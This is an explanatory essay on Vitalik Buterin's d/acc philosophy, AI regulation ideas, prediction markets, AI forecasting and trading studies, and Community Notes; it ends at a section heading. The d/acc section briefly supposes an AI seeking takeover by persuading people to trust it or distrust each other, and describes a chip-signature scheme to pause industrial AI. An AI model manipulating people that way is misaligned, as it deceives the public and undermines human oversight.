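# Vitalik Buterin on info finance, d/acc and who pays for good collective reasoning

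## Buterin's essays and the concepts they rest on

Vitalik Buterin is the co-founder of Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) described as the world's second most valuable blockchain and which he created at 19. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Buterin also writes long essays on technology and governance, and several are about how large groups of people can find out what is true and decide what to do about it. He has used betting for this purpose for years. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, he says he wrote about governing by prediction market in 2014, began using an early betting platform called Augur in 2015 and made $58,000 on the 2020 US election. He also invested in Polymarket, the betting platform behind his best-known examples, as part of a $45 million funding round, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik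 Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*.

### The texts from 2023 to 2026

The first of the essays, Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), appeared on 27 November as a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" had called for faster technological growth driven by markets. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but added that direction matters as well as speed, because some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others and "the formula of 'maximize profit' will not arrive at them automatically". Much of his later work on funding starts from that remark, because if profit does not lead people to build the right tools, somebody has to pay for them in another way.

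In November 2024, days after the US presidential election, Buterin published his essay on info finance, his name for markets that people design to learn something. On 5 January 2025 he returned to the themes of 2023 in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), where he restated his philosophy of technology, answered critics from the field of AI safety and set out his ideas on paying for open research.

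His public statements in 2026 are more critical. In February he complained that prediction markets had drifted toward sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin outlines how Ethereum could play a key role ...* (2026) covers a post from the same month in which he revisited his ideas on crypto and AI and criticized the race toward artificial general intelligence. In April, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. On 28 November he published a long essay arguing against the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race ahead of the rest.

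### What d/acc leaves out

The name d/acc is a variation on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants people to speed up protective technologies ahead of harmful ones without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other because small, free communities can survive where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He expects easy attack to lead to war and then rule by the strongest. He illustrates this link with historical cases but does not test it.

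In January 2025 Buterin explained d/acc by removing one component at a time. Without "defensive", he argued, it becomes e/acc with power spread more widely. That may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but where attack is easier than defense, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in charge for good. This version also offers no good answer to the danger that humans as a whole lose power to AI systems.

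Without the "decentralized" in d/acc, a central authority would provide the safety. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk, citing three examples from the Covid pandemic: government-funded virus research that may have started it, coercive mandates that caused a political backlash, and the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. The last example bears most directly on collective reasoning, because a single trusted body was wrong on a question of fact and so was everyone who deferred to it.

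Without "acceleration", d/acc would be an attempt to slow technology down. Buterin argues against this because growth has done people a great deal of good, so delaying it does harm, and because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead of those who hold back. He admits that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not believe it can work forever.

### The objection from short timelines

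The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They granted that society could build all these defenses if it had fifty years to prepare, but human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that the defenses could therefore arrive too late, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology, with rules that powerful people will dislike. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little on this point beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

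Buterin's reply starts with reasons to be careful about regulation. California's bill SB-1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster. He therefore settled on two rules that would not depend on the technology of one year.

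The milder rule is legal liability. If users must pay for the damage their AI systems do, they will want systems that follow their intentions closely. Some users are too poor to pay, or anonymous, so Buterin would extend liability to the companies that build the models or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding owners liable for equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Laboratories and data centers would then have a financial reason to secure their machines, and private money would fund defense without a subsidy.

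If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the bodies would have to authorize every machine or none, and no army could quietly obtain an exemption. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices.

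Since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by withholding its own. That makes a pause easy to start, but governments may be reluctant to give away that power. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps to gain time for building defenses, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The chips, signing bodies and inspections must all be in place before the critical moment, and if that moment is a few years away, they may come too late, which is the same weakness his critics found in the original essay.

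He kept to this position in December 2025, when US senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on AI data centers. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres* (2025) reports that Buterin preferred being able to make a deep cut later and wanted any limits to separate huge clusters from small systems. According to Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he was backing a slowdown in the race to build data centers by 9 November 2026.

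The essay of 28 November is about who should slow AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticized SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the proposal that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still favors a global pause, but Alexander also wants to keep open a "Plan C". As Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care about safety would race to widen their lead, pause together when they are about to reach dangerous superintelligence, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

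Buterin bases his objection on a moral rule he says he learned from Alexander, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Plan C fails this rule. If several laboratories followed it, each could see the others as the threat, and an arms race would result, according to the summary of his argument in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He proposes public access to models, defenses spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and international oversight. In January 2025 he had objected similarly to a plan for the United States to win the AI race and then impose limits on China; he wanted to "limit everyone on an equal footing". He accepts slowing AI through shared measures but rejects letting one side win first. He claims only "medium confidence" in any of this, and parts of these proposals conflict, because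 nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a limit on industrial hardware would not affect copies running on laptops.

### Info defense and its tools

d/acc covers physical, biological and computer security, and a fourth field that Buterin calls info defense: helping people to resist deception and judge claims well. An AI that wanted to take over, he writes, might do it by persuading people "either to trust it, or to distrust each other".

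He sorts the tools of this field by the setting they suit. Community Notes is for hostile settings, where some participants want to mislead the rest. It shows a note on an X post when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful. Pol.is is for reasonably cooperative settings. It is an online tool in which people vote on each other's short statements and see where their opinions cluster. In 2023 he treated defense against attackers and better group judgement as separate subjects. By 2025 he thought similar ideas lay behind both, and he listed prediction markets as valuable in both hostile and cooperative settings.

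In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In a scene set in 2042, Buterin imagines a new virus and prediction markets that show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A contract that pays $1 if the count reaches 10,000 by a fixed date, and nothing otherwise, would trade at about 60 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 75% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract; in general, a buyer who believes the probability is *q* and pays a price *p* expects to gain *q* − *p*. Such purchases push the price up. A trader who puts the probability at 50% will instead pay 40 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the count stays below 10,000, and expects to gain 10 cents. The price settles when nobody with money to spare expects to profit from moving it. It is only a rough measure of probability, because fees, the cost of tying up money and traders'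 dislike of risk all shift it a little.

The same arithmetic explains why a market might stay accurate even when some traders try to manipulate it. Somebody who pushes the price from 60 to 80 cents to cause a panic gives anyone who knows better an expected profit of 20 cents a contract for betting the other way. According to Yellow, a crypto news site, Buterin has also argued that a price confined between zero and one leaves less room for the pump-and-dump schemes of ordinary markets. In the info finance essay, he acknowledges that if everyone believed the prices without question, a rich manipulator could set them and nobody would dare to bet the other way.

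### Info finance

People can learn from almost any market. An airline's share price falls when investors fear a pandemic, but it also moves with fuel costs, wages and interest rates, and the information is a by-product of trading ownership of companies. Info finance makes information the market's purpose. Buterin describes it as a discipline in which you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information" from the people who trade, as quoted in *Info Finance*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He compares the approach to "correct-by-construction" software, which programmers write so that it meets its specification from the start.

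The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Buterin draws on, had already defined information markets in *Issues In Information Market Design* as those whose main purpose is to gather information, as opposed to hedging risk or entertaining people. Buterin's term, "info finance", covers prediction markets as well as other designs, such as decision markets, which estimate how a chosen measure would turn out under each available decision. Some crypto projects let people speculate on tokens tied to individuals, and the price is supposed to reflect a person's future reputation. Buterin regards these as a crude form of info finance, because the price measures something too vague to be useful and is prone to self-reinforcing bubbles.

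Buterin describes info finance as a three-sided market. Bettors make predictions, readers look at them, and the market produces the forecast as a public good. A public good benefits many people whether or not they paid, so private buyers pay for too little of it. A forecast fits this description well because one person's reading does not use it up, and a price that traders can see is hard to hide from everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024) quotes him describing Polymarket as "a betting site for the participants and a news site for everyone else".

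His favorite example is Venezuela's election of July 2024. The day after the vote he noticed protests against a rigged result but paid little attention, since he assumed President Nicolás Maduro would cheat and the protests would fail. Then he saw on Polymarket that people had bet more than $100,000 on whether Maduro would fall, at a price that implied a 23% chance. This led him to read about the opposition, which he found far better organized than he had supposed, though Maduro stayed in power.

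The story shows that a reader who bets nothing can still get a signal about which news deserves attention. It is almost no evidence that 23% was the right number, because it is a single case and an event with that probability fails to happen about three times in four. It also comes from an investor in the platform. Buterin himself recommends only reading the news and the prices together and finding out why when they disagree.

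### Three claims about markets

Buterin's writings contain three claims about markets that are easy to run together, and each could be true while the others are false.

Buterin holds that a market can find an answer. This is a claim about accuracy, and it can be tested by collecting many forecasts. If it is right, about 60% of the events that a market prices at 60% should happen, and the prices should be more accurate than polls or experts at comparable cost. The test is the same whoever funds the market.

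Trading revenue can pay for the answer only if some traders lose money. In the virus example, the two sides put up 60 cents and 40 cents, and the winner collects the full $1. Trading creates no money, so if the better-informed trader expects to gain 15 cents, others must lose 15 cents on average. A presidential election attracts plenty of traders who will lose money. On most other questions, according to an argument that Buterin reports, "there are not enough naive traders for sophisticated traders to take profit from", and a sponsor has to cover the difference. He expects AI traders to make that sum small, but a sponsor would still have to pay it.

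Buterin also claims that a market-like contest can allocate donated money. In deep funding, which he presented in the January 2025 essay, AI models compete to estimate how much each project contributed to a result, and a human jury checks a sample of the estimates. He wants such a mechanism to fund public goods with an accuracy "that at least approximates the way that markets fund private goods". The money comes from donors rather than from traders' losses, so donors still decide how large the fund is, even if the contest divides it well.

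## Using AI traders to make small prediction markets accurate

Buterin thinks many of the most interesting uses of info finance involve small questions, such as whether a message really comes from Elon Musk, whether a website is a scam or whether other laboratories could repeat a published experiment. He imagines "millions of mini-markets for decisions that individually have relatively low consequence", in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution.

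A skilled trader will not analyze a question in detail for a few hundred dollars of profit, so the price in a small market reflects little research. Small markets also have few naive traders. *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* gives the example of a market on whether a clinical trial will show more than 50% efficacy. An AI system can research the question far more cheaply than a person, so Buterin expects that even a market with $10 of trading volume could produce reasonably good information, with a small subsidy if necessary.

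He made an earlier version of this argument in a January 2024 essay on crypto and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) quotes him admitting that prediction markets had never reached the scale their supporters hoped for, and naming AI traders as the new factor. Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quotes his example of a market with a $50 subsidy. People would ignore it, he argued, but thousands of AIs, each costing less than $1 an hour, would compete to answer. The reward on any one question might be tiny, but an AI that forecasts well in general might earn its developer millions.

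Somebody also has to settle each bet, and an hour of a person's time would cost more than a tiny market is worth. Buterin would let AIs settle most bets and have people judge only the few disputes in which both sides had committed large sums.

### What a correct answer costs

Robin Hanson devised a rule that lets a sponsor calculate how large a subsidy must be. His *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) describes an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. Traders therefore do not have to find someone to take the other side. The sponsor chooses a number, *b*, and the larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price.

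Suppose a trader moves the price of an event from *p* to *q*. If the event happens, the trader's profit is *b* ln(*q*/*p*). If it does not, the profit is *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). One of these is a gain and the other a loss. A trader who is right that the probability is *q* therefore expects to earn

*b* × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy of *q* from *p*, a measure of how far apart two probability estimates are. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) calls this a well-known property of Hanson's rule. Traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to exactly the probability they believe.

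The sponsor pays whatever the traders gain as a group. If one trader moves the price from *p* to *q* and another moves it on to *r*, the two payments add up to *b* ln(*r*/*p*). The total depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade. In a market with two outcomes that opens at 50%, the sponsor loses at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, which happens when traders push the price of the correct answer to 100%. With *N* outcomes the limit is *b* ln *N*, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) states.

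If a market opens at 50% and good research would show that the probability is 70%, a trader who moves the price to 70% earns about 0.082*b* on average. The trader cannot know beforehand what the research will show, but the expected profit is the same if the research is equally likely to point to 70% or 30%. The research is worth doing if 0.082*b* covers its cost.

| Cost of research | *b* needed | Most the sponsor can lose | Trader's gain if the event happens | Trader's loss if it does not |
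|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 608 | $421 | $205 | $311 |
| 10 cents | 1.2 | 84 cents | 41 cents | 62 cents |

The sponsor must set aside enough to cover the maximum loss but expects to lose much less. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the expected loss as *b* times the relative entropy of the closing price from the opening price. Here that equals the $50 or 10 cents the trader expects to earn. This supports Buterin's main point, because the subsidy falls in proportion to the cost of research. It also fits his figure of $10 in volume. If a single $10 purchase moves the price from 50% to 70%, *b* is about 20 and the buyer expects to earn $1.61, which is too little for a person but enough for an AI that costs 10 cents to run.

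Buterin's picture of thousands of AIs working on one question fits less well. A maximum subsidy of $50 means that *b* is about 72, so the move from 50% to 70% is worth $5.94 in total. If a thousand AIs each spent 10 cents on research, they would spend $100 competing for about $6. The subsidy can pay for at most a few dozen separate investigations.

Small corrections are also expensive for their size. Moving the price from 50% to 55% earns about 0.005*b*, a sixteenth of the reward for moving it to 70%. For that reward to cover 10 cents of research, the sponsor would have to risk about $14. A subsidy of less than a dollar is therefore enough to correct a badly wrong price, but not to make it precise.

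Fees matter more as the market shrinks. A five-cent fee would take half the expected profit in the 10-cent case. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed recorded trading from four sets of markets on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange, and found that agents that traded naively could do badly because of fees and losing bets. Buterin relies on newer blockchains, which he says have made transactions cheap enough.

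Related questions can share a subsidy. Hanson showed that once a sponsor has paid for markets on rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, it costs no more to add bets on every combination, such as rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday. But when there are many combinations, updating all the prices can take an impractical amount of computing power.

### Markets that compare decisions

Decision markets use conditional bets of this kind to help people choose. Suppose a city must choose between policies A and B and wants to maximize some measure *M*. In Buterin's design, people bet on which policy the city will choose, and they also trade a contract that pays *M* dollars if the city chooses A and nothing otherwise. If the bets imply a 0.4 chance of A and the contract costs $24, traders expect *M* to be 24/0.4 = 60 under A. If the matching contract for B costs $33, they expect 33/0.6 = 55 under B.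 Traders therefore expect a better result from A, and the contract for B costs more only because the city is more likely to choose B.

These prices show how *M* varies with the decision, which may differ from the decision's effect on *M*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a market on the economy if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is bad, and it might then stay bad. The market could correctly predict a worse economy after a Democratic victory, but voters couldn't tell from its price whether Democratic policies do any harm.

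The distortion can be large enough to make the worse policy look better. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and under B, *M* is 70 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. *M* is always 5 higher under A. The city sees what kind of year is coming and chooses A in 70% of bad years but only 10% of good ones, which still makes 40% overall. Traders who knew all this, but not what kind of year was coming, would expect *M* to be 48.75 under A and 62.5 under B, so anyone who followed the market would reject the better policy.

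If the city chose by lottery instead, both policies would get the same mix of good and bad years, and the prices would imply 60 for A and 55 for B, a gap that matches the true difference. The city could use the lottery in only 5% of cases and cancel the bets in the rest, but traders' expected profit would then fall to a twentieth, and the sponsor would need a *b* twenty times as large to attract the same research. Nobody will choose a government by lottery, but randomizing is practical for small, repeated decisions, such as which of two reminder letters to send, and these are the decisions Buterin has most in mind.

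### How well AI systems forecast

Cheap research is useful only if it is good, and the best AI forecasters now seem to match the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute could not distinguish the leading system, made by Cassi AI, from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). However, the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that they were being compared with AI systems that keep improving.

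A result from 1 December 2026 avoids that problem because people and AIs competed in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by a negligible 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outranked every individual bot.

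Beating a market price is harder than matching a good forecaster. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed ForecastBench questions from betting and forecasting platforms. Forecasters saw each question's market price before answering. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated that price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, likewise found that leading general models added almost nothing to a liquid market's price.

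A new market on a minor question has no good price for an AI to repeat, so the AI has to forecast well without one. Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline runs with and without the market price. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where a constant forecast of 50% earns 50 points. These baseline models lacked the research tools of the leading systems, which makes the result a less serious problem for Buterin. The other half of ForecastBench consists of questions generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia, with no betting platform involved. On those questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in July. AI traders therefore look most promising on small questions with plenty of relevant data. There is less evidence that they would do well on unusual, one-off questions that nobody has priced.

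### What happened when AI agents traded

Good forecasts do not always lead to good trades. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market, and lost 1.1% on average. Models that did more research did no better.

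Six accounts over eight weeks are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The losses also do not show that the same models would fail in Buterin's mini-markets. On Kalshi they had to beat prices already shaped by other traders, whereas a subsidized market that opens at 50% rewards anyone with some relevant knowledge. Some of the loss may come from trading technique. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an agent's forecasts fixed and changed only which bets it made and how large they were, which improved the results in a modest, preliminary sample.

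Developers of specialized systems report far better results. One founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories prove little about the typical agent, since founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents, all running the same model, that traded cryptocurrency with their users' real money for 21 days. As a group, they showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall.

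The experiment closest to Buterin's proposal used Hanson's rule and only AI traders. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three traders part of the information about a yes-or-no question. The parts together revealed the answer, but each trader had to infer what the others knew from price changes. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets at four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. That probability fell to 0.73 at the third level and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the hardest.

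In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with stronger models, which did better at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often as the earlier models, though more of the failed markets ended near 50% instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. People seem to reach a similar limit in such experiments. AI traders can evidently combine scattered information when each needs to reason about only one or two others. Many small questions are probably that simple, because one trader can find everything relevant with a search.

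### Errors that AI traders share

A market corrects mistakes best when its traders make different ones. AI traders may run on the same few models and read the same web pages, and if so, they will often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two AIs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of a thousand AIs is only about as good as averaging two independent forecasts.

Some evidence supports this. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price, although this does not prove that the forecasters copied it. In Wilson's tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did, so including more bots did not help. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) describes simulations in which AI traders learned by experimenting. When many of them traded together, their experiments added noise to prices,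 each trader learned less, and the market became less efficient.

Unlike in a simple average, accurate traders in a market gain money and influence, while inaccurate ones lose both. Anyone who avoids an error that other traders share can profit from it, so developers have a reason to build AIs that work differently from the rest. Whether this works again depends on the size of the reward. If every AI leaves the price at 50% when the true probability is 70%, a person who knows better earns 10 cents in the smallest market and $50 in the larger one. Buterin expects people to join when trading on a question suddenly grows, but until then they have little reason to correct the AIs.

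### Manipulating a price that people trust

Under Hanson's rule, the manipulation that Buterin warns of would be cheap in a small market. Suppose the true chance that a website is honest is 50% and its owner wants the market to show 80%. In the market with a maximum subsidy of 84 cents, the owner needs $1.11 to move the price and loses 27 cents on average, a loss that a scammer would happily accept.

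But another trader can earn the same 27 cents by moving the price back, which more than covers 10 cents of research. If AIs are watching, the owner has to pay again after each correction. This defense works only if the AIs give their own research more weight than the price. An AI that treats the 80% price as good evidence will leave it there, which is the situation Buterin fears.

Experiments give mixed results on how long a false price lasts. Galanis opened markets at 30%, 50% or 70% and found that the opening price had no clear effect on average accuracy, though it did affect accuracy at the hardest level. In a field experiment that Galanis cites, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets with human traders and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

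Sponsors can make manipulation more expensive by choosing a larger *b*. To make the push from 50% to 80% cost $1,000 on average, a sponsor must set *b* to about 4,480 and be ready to lose about $3,100, more than seven times the subsidy needed to pay for $50 of human research. However cheap AI research becomes, a market with a subsidy of cents is safe from manipulation only when nobody gains much by changing its answer.

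### Paying for forecasts without a market

If AIs supply the information, a sponsor could buy a forecast from one of them instead of sponsoring a market. Alexander notes that markets cover few questions and that traders exploit the wording of the rules, while an AI forecaster will answer almost anything on request. It can also answer conditional questions, with no bets to refund if the condition isn't met.

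Direct forecasts might also address the problem of causation, which a market cannot do because it can pay out only on events that people can observe. A user could ask an AI for a forecast under every combination of background conditions, then ask again with only the decision changed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for an AI. This approach is still unproven. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with a strategy game called Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

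With a single forecaster, the two methods are nearly the same. Hanson designed his rule so that a market with one trader works as an ordinary scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to accuracy, and adding more traders does not raise the sponsor's cost. A market is also open to anyone, so the sponsor doesn't have to decide in advance which AI is best, someone with private knowledge can profit by using it, and rivals can challenge a biased forecast. These benefits are small when any good AI would find the answer on a public web page, but they matter more when knowledge is scattered or readers would not trust a forecast from one company.

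A sponsor can also combine the methods by buying an AI forecast and opening the market at that price. Hanson notes that sponsors minimize their expected payments by starting from their own best estimate. With *b* at 608, a market that opens at 65% and correctly ends at 70% costs about $3.42 on average, compared with $50 if it opens at 50%. The sponsor pays only for what traders add to the forecast. However, the most it can lose rises from $421 to $638, because the opening price might be wrong.

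## Community Notes and markets that predict a trusted human judgement

The markets described so far pay out on something that people can eventually observe, such as an election result or the effect of a policy, but no later event will show whether a post was misleading or a correction was fair. Somebody has to judge that, and readers who distrust the judge will ignore the verdict. Community Notes, one of Buterin's main examples of info defense, lets people who distrust each other reach a verdict together. Twitter, now X, launched it as a pilot in January 2021. Keith Coleman, one of the developers of Community Notes, recalls in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that Covid was a good test because a note on such a polarizing topic had to win over people "who normally disagree".

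### How X scores a note

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits a model to all the ratings. The model's prediction for the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* is

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is higher for generous raters, and *i*ₙ is the note's own term, or helpfulness score. The last two symbols stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match, so it accounts for the part of a rating that comes from taking sides. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings, without X asking raters about their politics. Raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint values. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that negative values correspond closely to left-leaning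 raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

X shows a note when the note's own term is high enough. X's documentation has put the standard threshold at 0.40, and the company has added further checks over the years.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters with viewpoint −1 and 20 right-leaning raters with viewpoint +1 rate two notes. All the raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *μ* is 0.3.

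| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches the ratings. A simple vote would favor note A, and its share of the vote would rise if more left-leaning raters joined, but its own term would stay at 0.20.

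The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls each note's term toward zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. If the penalty had the weight of two extra ratings, note B would score about 0.32 after five ratings and 0.41 after twenty. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, put the effective minimum for showing a note at ten ratings.

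### Agreement between opponents

Buterin wrote an essay about Community Notes in August 2023. He liked that no editor or panel of experts picks the notes, and that X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation. His main complaint was the algorithm's complexity, since engineers had added many special rules to the basic model and few users could follow them all. Because X runs the official calculation, users cannot stop the company from changing its rules, though they can check whether it followed them.

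Buterin also discussed misinformation in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The host introduced the topic as the problem of identifying "what everyone will agree is misinformation, without having to trust anyone". This is a narrower aim than identifying what is false. A true note can fail because one side rejects it, and a note can pass even though it repeats a mistake that both sides share.

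It may take very few people to block a note. If three of the 15 right-leaning raters who liked note B change their minds, its overall approval falls only from 75% to 72%, but its own term drops to 0.375 and X stops showing it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. This evidence does not prove that the campaign caused the note to lose its status, because scores also change as ordinary ratings arrive, but organized minorities have a good reason to try such campaigns under this model.

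### Accuracy, speed and effect on sharing

The notes that reach readers seem to be reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may be lower for breaking news. Miller and colleagues also cite two studies of sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them.

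Most proposed notes never have this effect because X never shows them. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. In June 2026 the rate for human-written notes was 10.4%, but that measure is more generous because it leaves out most notes with fewer than ten ratings.

SpaceXAI employs the team that runs Community Notes, which is neither a market nor a grant-funded project, and volunteers write and rate the notes. Their attention is scarce. Of the notes that had no verdict yet in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have nevertheless adopted the approach, and Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own version.

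### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, but people still do all the rating. Each AI writer must first pass an automatic check of its 50 most recent notes, which tests for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes raters approve minus the number they reject, divided by the total. A writer with a 10% hit rate may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500.

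SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. It works through posts on which users have requested a note or raised doubts, for example by asking the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. One model estimates which posts are likely to get an approved note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Once a published note has three ratings, another model checks every minute whether it still has a good chance of approval and deletes it if not.

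In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, but used only 22% of the ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as other writers did. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Speed is still a weakness, because even in the broadest feed open to AI writers, half the posts were more than three hours old when they arrived.

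Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them at the end of that period, all other writers together produced about 11% fewer than before, and some of those notes came from other AI systems. So AI writers seem to have added far more notes than they displaced, but people probably write fewer successful notes than before.

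Li and Bakker at MIT ran an outside test from November 2025 to January 2026. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. However, AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

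In individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. Raters found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative, but were also more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

### Predicting a judgement instead of making it

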